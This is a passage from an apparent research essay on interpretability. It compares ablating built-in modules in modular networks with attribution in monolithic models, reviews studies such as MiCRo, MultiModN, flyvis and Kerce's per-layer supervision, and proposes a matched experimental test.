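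The study does include one comparison of separate and joint removals. In Falcon, the researchers removed each type of component from the early, middle and late thirds of the network separately, as well as from the whole network. The drops in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Test and component | Early | Middle | Late | Sum | All three thirds together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, linear-time | 31.3 | 11.4 | 3.0 | 45.7 | 34.4 |
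| MMLU, attention | 29.0 | 12.7 | 1.5 | 43.2 | 34.0 |
| HellaSwag, linear-time | 23.8 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 32.0 | 24.7 |
| HellaSwag, attention | 7.0 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 19.0 | 14.3 |

In every row, the joint effect is smaller than the sum, which would normally suggest dependence. In the first three rows, though, joint removal lowered the score to about the 25% expected from guessing, so a floor could explain the gap. The last row is different because the model still scored 36.9% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. The interaction there is −4.7 points, but with 2,000 questions its 95% interval would be about ±6 points if the errors were independent, so even this row doesn't clearly establish dependence.

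### Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues, 2025) describes MiCRo, a model whose experts have assigned roles, unlike those in most mixture-of-experts models. Each layer has four experts, one each for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. Each expert is a complete transformer block with its own attention and feed-forward network, copied from an existing language model.

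The researchers first trained the experts on 3,055 worked examples, in which another language model had labelled each phrase with the expert that should process it. They then trained the router on the same examples, with the rest of the model frozen. Finally, they trained the whole model on a large general dataset without assigning phrases to experts, and the division of labour remained.

The researchers removed the experts one at a time. Removing the logic expert sharply reduced accuracy on maths problems, and removing the language expert caused large drops on most tests. Removing the social expert improved maths scores, although the project page, *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026), describes the gains as slight.

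The social expert thus has a negative individual effect on maths, but its output may not be harmful in itself. According to the online demonstration *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoner (MiCRo) Expert Routing Visualizer*, disabling an expert redistributes its share of the tokens among the others. Maths performance may improve because the logic or language expert handles those tokens better, in which case the problem is that the router sent them to the social expert.

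Some of the reported gains also come from selection. For MMLU and a set of reasoning tasks called BBH, AlKhamissi and colleagues report the best result obtained by removing at most one expert. This is the best score from five versions, including the intact model, so it cannot be lower than the intact model's score. If all five versions were equally good and their errors were independent, choosing the best would still raise the score by about 1.2 standard errors on average.

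The study has two baselines, both trained on the same total amount of data. "Mixture of blocks" has the same kind of experts without assigned roles, and "dense" has no experts at all. These are the accuracies in per cent for the two larger starting models:

| Starting model | Version | School maths (GSM8K) | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Dense | 36.8 | 29.7 | 30.4 |
| | Mixture of blocks | 30.5 | 27.1 | 27.4 |
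| | MiCRo | 34.7 | 31.2 | 29.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Dense | 58.0 | 48.6 | 44.1 |
| | Mixture of blocks | 51.6 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| | MiCRo | 57.2 | 45.4 | 42.0 |

Assigning roles recovers most of the maths accuracy that the model loses when it is divided into experts. MiCRo scores higher than the dense model on MMLU at the smaller size but 3.2 points lower at the larger size, a gap well beyond the standard errors of about 0.4 points. The researchers compared the two models' scores and similarity to human behaviour, but they didn't test whether analysis after training could find equivalent parts in the dense model.

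The specialisation also depends on the architecture. When the experts were only feed-forward networks that shared one attention mechanism, as in most mixture-of-experts models, the same training did not produce the intended roles in the larger models.

AlKhamissi and colleagues removed two experts together only in examples of written responses, where they kept the language expert and one other. They reported no test scores for those combinations. Only 15 combinations of the four experts keep at least one, and the intact model and the four individual removals cover five of them. Running each test on the other ten would show, for example, whether the social expert still lowers maths scores when the logic expert is missing.

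### Individual and joint changes side by side

No published study appears to have shown, beyond noise, that removing a trained network's built-in modules together leads to different conclusions than removing them individually. The tables for the robot controller DCDP and the agent memory LAMB come close, but the interactions between modules are too uncertain to establish a difference. *Conditional Co-Ablation* has a clearer result, but it tested attention heads that researchers grouped after training.

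*Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (2026) includes all four combinations of two design choices. Its network consists of modules that exchange information. One choice is whether a signal called a phase or the content of the modules determines which of them communicate. The other is whether a linear rule or a softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1, combines what they send. The researchers trained every version from scratch and tested it on two sets of questions about simple images:

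| Version | Sort-of-CLEVR accuracy (%) | SQOOP accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phase and linear (main model) | 91.9 | 72.9 |
| Phase and softmax | 91.6 | 69.3 |
| Content and linear | 90.7 | 70.2 |
| Content and softmax | 91.1 | 72.5 |

On SQOOP, changing either choice alone lowers accuracy, by 3.6 points for softmax and 2.7 for content. Changing both lowers it by only 0.4 points, which suggests that the two choices only need to match. Someone who saw only the individual results would conclude instead that both original choices help. The interaction is 0.4 − 3.6 − 2.7 = −5.9 points.

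We would expect these numbers if individual and joint changes led to different conclusions, but the researchers consider all four versions to be within noise of one another, with five training runs each. The last version also differs in more than the two choices, because its modules attend to each other directly instead of through a shared channel. A single change did have a clear effect in the same study: removing the modules' preferences for particular parts of the image lowered accuracy on Sort-of-CLEVR by one point, but reduced accuracy on SQOOP to 50%, the level of guessing, in every training run.

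## Would attribution in a matched monolithic model do as well?

An analyst can also find selective parts to ablate in a model that has no built-in modules, as in the study of language neurons described earlier. A modular design therefore improves interpretability only if we learn more from ablating its modules than we would from post-hoc attribution in a comparable monolithic model.

A limited literature search found no direct test of this claim, though one may exist. Some studies have included both modular and monolithic models. AlKhamissi and colleagues included a dense baseline, and Borobia and colleagues included an ordinary transformer, but neither group used attribution to choose parts of the monolithic model.

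### Why a fair comparison is difficult

The two models have different units to ablate. A modular model may have a sound encoder with a million parameters, while a monolithic model may spread the same function over thousands of neurons that also have other functions. The analyst has to decide how many of those neurons to ablate, and ablating more of them tends to do more damage whatever their function.

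The models also can't match in every respect at once. For example, a mixture-of-experts layer might use 8 of its 128 experts for each token. A monolithic layer with the same number of parameters would do 16 times as much computation per token, and one with the same computation per token would have a sixteenth of the parameters. In either case, the two models will probably reach different scores. Stopping the better model's training early could equalise the scores, but that model would then have seen less data.

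| Match on | Reason | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Both models can learn the same things | Score, if one design learns faster |
| Total parameters | Neither model has more room for backup | Computation per input |
| Computation per input | Both models cost the same to run | Total parameters |
| Score | Both scores have the same room to fall | Size or amount of training |

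The conclusion can depend on the choice of match, as Dhawan (2026) found in *FlyHack* with flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system. The 64 cell types in flyvis and the connections between them follow a map of the real fly brain. These divisions come from anatomy, but an experimenter can silence each cell type or connection type as a unit, much like a module. Dhawan compared flyvis with ordinary convolutional networks of three sizes, trained on the same task, estimating motion in video.

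One test measured how much an attacker had to alter a moving pattern before the network output the wrong direction. At one contrast setting, the smallest successful change was 23% of the contrast for flyvis, 13% for the network with the same number of parameters, and 21% for the two larger networks. Someone who compared flyvis only with the parameter-matched network would have credited the fly's wiring with robustness that larger ordinary networks also have.

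Matching parameter counts also left other differences. Flyvis trained for 250,000 steps and the convolutional networks for 30,000. Flyvis had the larger error on a common set of videos, and nobody can now establish exactly which videos it trained on. A better design would match the data and the computation, and include monolithic models of several sizes to check whether the conclusion holds against each.

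### What the nearest studies compared

*MultiModN* (Swamy, Satayeva and colleagues, 2023) compares a modular and a monolithic design on ten prediction tasks in medicine, education and weather. In its modular design, also called MultiModN, each type of input has its own encoder. The encoders run in a fixed order, and each one updates a shared list of numbers called the state. Small decoders make predictions from the state. The monolithic baseline joins the features from all inputs into one long list and passes it to a single decoder. Both designs start from the same extracted features, so the comparison isolates how each design combines those features. The paper reports that MultiModN performs as well as the baseline, so the two models are nearly matched on data and score.

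They also argue that joining inputs in this way makes many post-hoc techniques "difficult or impossible". Running attribution on the baseline and comparing the results with MultiModN's would test that claim directly. Some attribution should be possible, because the features from each input occupy a known part of the list and an analyst can replace them.

Ablation is cleaner in MultiModN, though, because the model can skip an encoder and the analyst doesn't have to choose a replacement value. The baseline requires padding in place of a missing input, and padding can carry information. Doctors may order fewer scans for patients who are less ill, so a model trained on padded records can learn that a missing scan means a mild case. If an analyst then ablates the scan by padding, the model loses the information in the scan and its predictions also shift towards "mild".

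MultiModN's built-in explanation shows how its prediction changes after each encoder. These changes measure each input's contribution in only one order of adding the inputs, so if two inputs carry the same information, the first gets most of the credit. Swamy and colleagues also calculate a modularity score from the connections between parts, which approaches 1 for MultiModN and is 0 for the baseline. That score describes the architecture, and Béna and Goodman's experiment showed that a network can score highly on such an index while its modules barely specialise.

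Mittal and colleagues generated their data from rules, so they knew the right answers. For example, the inputs 1 and 2 should give 3 if the rule is addition and 2 if it is multiplication. With enough capacity, their monolithic networks could compute anything the modular ones could, so differences in behaviour would come from training. But they compared the two kinds of network on performance. Their measures of specialisation record how strongly each module responds to each rule, so they can't be applied to a monolithic network. An analyst could use the same data to test attribution directly, by using it to choose neurons for each rule in the monolithic network and then checking whether ablating them harms performance on that rule alone.

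### Two transformers that differ only in training

The most closely matched pair comes from Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*. Kerce trained two small transformers with the same architecture, data and settings, each with six layers of six attention heads. The control learned in the usual way, from errors in its final prediction. The other model also had to predict the next token from the output of every earlier layer, with the loss

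$$L = L_{\text{final}} + 0.1 \sum_{\ell=0}^{4} \frac{\ell+1}{6}\, L_\ell$$

Here $L_\ell$ is the prediction loss at layer $\ell$, so later layers count for more. The aim was to make each layer contribute something useful of its own and to reduce backup between layers.

Kerce then set pairs of heads in the last layer to zero and measured the drop in the probability of the correct answer, in percentage points:

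| Task | Test cases | Drop with supervision at every layer | Drop in control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying capital letters from the context | 8 | 11.4 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Choosing a pronoun of the right gender | 16 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| Working out whom a pronoun refers to | 50 | −1.15 | −0.05 | 23 |

Kerce concludes that supervision at every layer exposes modularity that ordinary training hides. The ratio of 23 adds little support, because the 95% intervals for both of the effects it compares include zero. If we treat their errors as independent, Fieller's method can't exclude any ratio. The spread between test cases differs much more clearly. Its standard deviation is 6.32 points in the supervised model and 0.63 in the control, so these heads affect individual answers more in the supervised model. The result for capital letters is based on eight cases, and a heatmap in the same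 paper shows drops of 2.7 and 0.7 instead of 11.4 and 2.1.

A more serious problem is that Kerce ablated the same-numbered heads in both models and reports no search for the control's own best heads. The same function can end up in different heads when two networks are trained differently, and the heatmap suggests that this happened with gender. Ablating the pair of heads labelled as tracking named entities lowers the control's gender score by 3.3 points, while ablating the heads labelled for gender lowers the supervised model's by only 2.0. Attribution in the control might well have chosen the entity heads for this task, and the control would then have shown the larger effect.

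Kerce gives no test loss for either model, so we can't tell whether their scores match. Kerce also didn't ablate heads together with their suspected backups, so the small effects of ablation in the control model could mean that other heads compensate, as Kerce argues, or that the ablated heads do little in that model.

### Separate encoders and a single shared network

In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) adapted a single large network to predict activity in 1,000 brain regions of people watching television episodes and films. Earlier designs often had separate encoders for video, audio and text, so researchers could see which encoder the predictions for each region relied on. In the network Ying and colleagues adapted, the three inputs mix early, and they used attribution to find which input the predictions for each region relied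 on.

To find out which input mattered, the researchers replaced an input's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent it) with an average that carried no content. They did this for all eight combinations of the three inputs and calculated exact Shapley values. Video received 72.5% of the credit for predicting early visual cortex, and audio received 72.9% for auditory cortex, which matches what neuroscientists know about these regions. The map hardly changed when the replacement came from another stretch of film (correlation 0.994) or when they retrained the model with a different seed (0.996 or higher).

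This is good evidence that attribution can identify the important inputs without separate encoders. It doesn't show that attribution does as well as separate encoders, because the researchers compare their map with the earlier designs only by citing them. The models also differ in score. On unseen episodes, the best single model reached a correlation of 0.327 with brain activity, compared with 0.303 for TRIBE, an earlier design with separate encoders. Visual and auditory cortex are also an easy test, because the right answer for them was known in advance.

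Attribution to internal parts would be harder in this network. Its final stage reads one output each from the video, audio and text positions, but treating these as modules would be misleading because 15.3% of the prediction came from information that had moved from one input's positions to another's. The largest part of this, 7.5%, was video information at audio positions, so ablating the audio positions would also remove some video information. Separate encoders keep the inputs from mixing until after encoding.

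### How far we can trust the attributions

If the monolithic model did worse in a direct test, the cause could be a poor attribution method. One way to check a method is to compare its estimates with real interventions on every component. Dhawan did this in ten trained versions of flyvis, replacing each of the 604 types of connection in turn and measuring the effect on two behaviours. The results provide a complete set of individual effects for checking edge attribution patching, a fast method that estimates all the effects from gradients:

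| Replacement the method assumed | Replacement Dhawan used | Rank correlation | Top 20 connections found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.89 | 10 |
| Zero | Mean over other videos | 0.13 | 10 |
| Mean over other videos | Mean over other videos | 0.87 | 13 |

The method found about half of the 20 most important connections even when it assumed a different replacement from the one used in the real intervention. But it ranked the full set of effects well only when the two replacements matched.

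Accurate individual effects still didn't identify a small set of connections that could work alone. Dhawan kept only the top-ranked connections, set the rest to zero, and tested whether the model still responded normally to at least six of eight video clips. Passing this test took a median of 320 of the 604 connections when they were ranked by measured effect, and all 604 when they were ranked by edge attribution patching. A better attribution method couldn't have lowered the 320, because that ranking already used the true individual effects.

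The results also varied between trained networks. Dhawan silenced eight types of motion-detecting cell together in 50 versions of flyvis, all with the same wiring and task. Forty then responded normally to at most two of the eight clips, but two still passed the test. A comparison of one modular and one monolithic network could therefore reflect the particular pair chosen. Dhawan ran attribution only in flyvis, so we can't tell from the study whether it works equally well in the convolutional networks.

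Attribution may also have several correct answers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, then tested every possible subnetwork. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, each had about 536 interpretations, with the neurons acting as different combinations of logic gates. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match them perfectly to the network's activity.

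The number of explanations rose sharply with the size of the network, but fell as the network had to learn more tasks, up to about four. Large models learn many tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than their size suggests. This isn't guaranteed, since the last few layers of a larger digit-recognition network contained 3,209 valid subnetworks. Built-in modules have fixed boundaries, but the computation inside each module can be just as ambiguous.

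Attribution can show apparent structure even in a network that has learned nothing. Li and Li (2026), in *Pre-carved Niches*, trained the language model Pythia-410M from scratch and applied attribution before the first update and during training. For each task, they listed the 1% of feed-forward neurons with the highest attribution. Two of the tasks tested agreement between a word such as "this" or "these" and the noun after it, one with regular plurals and one with irregular plurals.

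The lists for these two tasks already shared 15.3% of their neurons while the weights were still random, about 3.6 times the researchers' 4.2% baseline for overlap that isn't specific to the pair. By step 80 the overlap had risen above 50%, so training accounts for most of it, but someone who saw only the trained model couldn't tell how much was there before training. Although this evidence comes from one size of model, two training runs and one grammatical construction, it is a good reason to include untrained networks as a control.

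### How to run a direct test

Suppose that a modular model answers questions about videos, with separate encoders for images, sound and subtitles. Its monolithic counterpart processes all three inputs in one network from the first layer. A direct test could go as follows:

1. Train at least six pairs of models, each with a different seed. Both models in a pair get the same data in the same order and do the same amount of computation per input. If they differ in size, train another monolithic model to match the modular one on parameters.
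2. Divide the questions into two halves. Choose the score, the replacement value and the smallest difference between the models that would matter.
3. On the first half, use attribution to choose three sets of components in the monolithic model, one for each encoder. For example, the sound set contains the components that matter most on questions about sound. Each set makes up the same share of its model as the corresponding encoder, and the sets don't overlap.
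4. Still on the first half, ablate each encoder and each set individually. Use the results to predict the individual effects on the second half, as well as the joint effects of every pair and of all three.
5. Measure those effects on the second half and compare them with the predictions.

The sixth pair matters because a two-sided sign test on five pairs gives p = 0.06 even if the same design wins all five. With six pairs, it gives p = 0.03 if the same design wins all six.

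The simplest prediction of a joint effect is the sum of the individual effects. An analyst can improve on this by measuring some pairs on the first half and including their interactions. The analyst has to use the same prediction rule and the same number of ablations for both models. The second half should include some new types of question, because otherwise the predictions of individual effects test little more than whether the measurements repeat.

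For step 3, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a strong current method. It gives every component a score, starting from zero. At each training step it draws a random number $k$, keeps roughly the $k$ components with the highest scores, and replaces the outputs of the others with values from a contrasting input. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. This produces a single ranking from which an analyst can take a set of any size. Older methods that learn which components to keep need a separate training run for each size. Arora and colleagues estimate that covering the range of sizes in their tests this way takes about 50 times as much compute.

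The method leads a public benchmark for this task with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A set of components that matched the full model's preference for the right answer at every size would score about 1. The chosen components therefore favour the right answer far more strongly than the whole model does, probably because the method leaves out components that oppose it. The method finds components that are sufficient for an answer, which may not be the ones whose removal does the most harm. For this test, the analyst should change the training goal so that the highest-ranked components are those that lower the score most when ablated together.

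### Measuring the difference

Average prediction error alone could give the wrong winner. If ablating any set in the monolithic model barely changes the score, the predictions will be close to the results even if the analyst knows nothing about the sets. A fairer measure compares the error with that of someone who always predicts the average drop:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t |\hat{d}_t - d_t|}{\sum_t |\bar{d} - d_t|}$$

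Here $d_t$ is the measured drop in test $t$, $\hat{d}_t$ is the predicted drop, and $\bar{d}$ is the average drop for that model on the first half of the questions. Perfect predictions give a skill of 1, and predictions no better than the average give 0. In this invented example, the average drop on the first half was 14 points for the modular model and 2 for the monolithic one:

| Model | Measured drops | Predicted drops | Average error | Skill |
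|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 2, 10, 30 | 4, 12, 26 | 2.7 | 0.75 |
| Monolithic | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.7 | 0 |

The monolithic model has the smaller error, but its predictions don't distinguish one ablation from another. Noise reduces skill most when the drops are small, so testing the monolithic model may require many more questions.

The report should also give the drops on the intended questions and on others, since two models can be equally predictable while only one has selective parts. It should account for each model's drawbacks across the full process. The monolithic model needs an attribution run for each function before any ablation, and Arora and colleagues used 5,000 training steps per method in part of their tests. The modular model doesn't need this search, but its design may lower the score or require more resources to train.

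Three controls would help to explain the result:

- Random sets of the same size, taken from the same layers, show the effect of general damage.
- Sets chosen by attribution in the untrained network, with its random starting weights, show how much of the result comes from the architecture and the inputs. The analyst ablates these sets in the trained version of that network.
- Sets chosen by attribution in the modular model, without regard to its boundaries, show whether the boundaries themselves help or whether modular training makes any method work better.

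These are the main possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Modules give higher skill for individual and joint effects | The design earns credit for interpretability on these tasks |
| Modules give higher skill for individual effects only | The boundaries separate functions, but the modules still interact in ways that are hard to predict |
| The two are equal within the margin chosen in advance | The design has no advantage in prediction, though it may cost less to analyse |
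| Attribution gives higher skill | The boundaries probably cut across the functions that the model learned |
| Attribution works well in the modular model but not in the monolithic one | Modular training separates functions, and an analyst can find them without the boundaries |
| Sets from the untrained network do as well as those from the trained one | Attribution has mainly picked up the architecture and the inputs |
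| Neither approach beats random sets | The test can't favour either design |

A result would apply only to the kind of module tested. Encoders receive different inputs, which encourages specialisation, but experts in a language model all receive the same kind of input, so testing them may give a different result.

### Are modules and sets of neurons comparable?

Someone could object that this test compares unlike things. A designer fixes a module's boundary before training, without knowing what the module will learn, whereas attribution picks neurons after training because they have large effects. An engineer can also take out a module and replace it, while the neurons that attribution picks may be scattered across every layer.

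But the test can be used even when the units differ, because in both models the analyst predicts the drop in score on the same questions and compares the prediction with the measured drop. Choosing the sets on one half of the questions and testing them on the other removes the benefit of picking neurons that looked important by chance. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar, pragmatic way to judge explanations that fit equally well, based on whether they let us predict or control what a model does.

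This reply applies only when the goal is prediction. A team that wants to swap its sound encoder for a better one benefits from a clean boundary even if the two models score equally. The choice of questions can also favour one design. Questions divided into images, sound and subtitles match the modular model's boundaries, so the test should also include questions grouped in other ways, such as counting objects or putting events in order. People who don't know either architecture should choose the groups.
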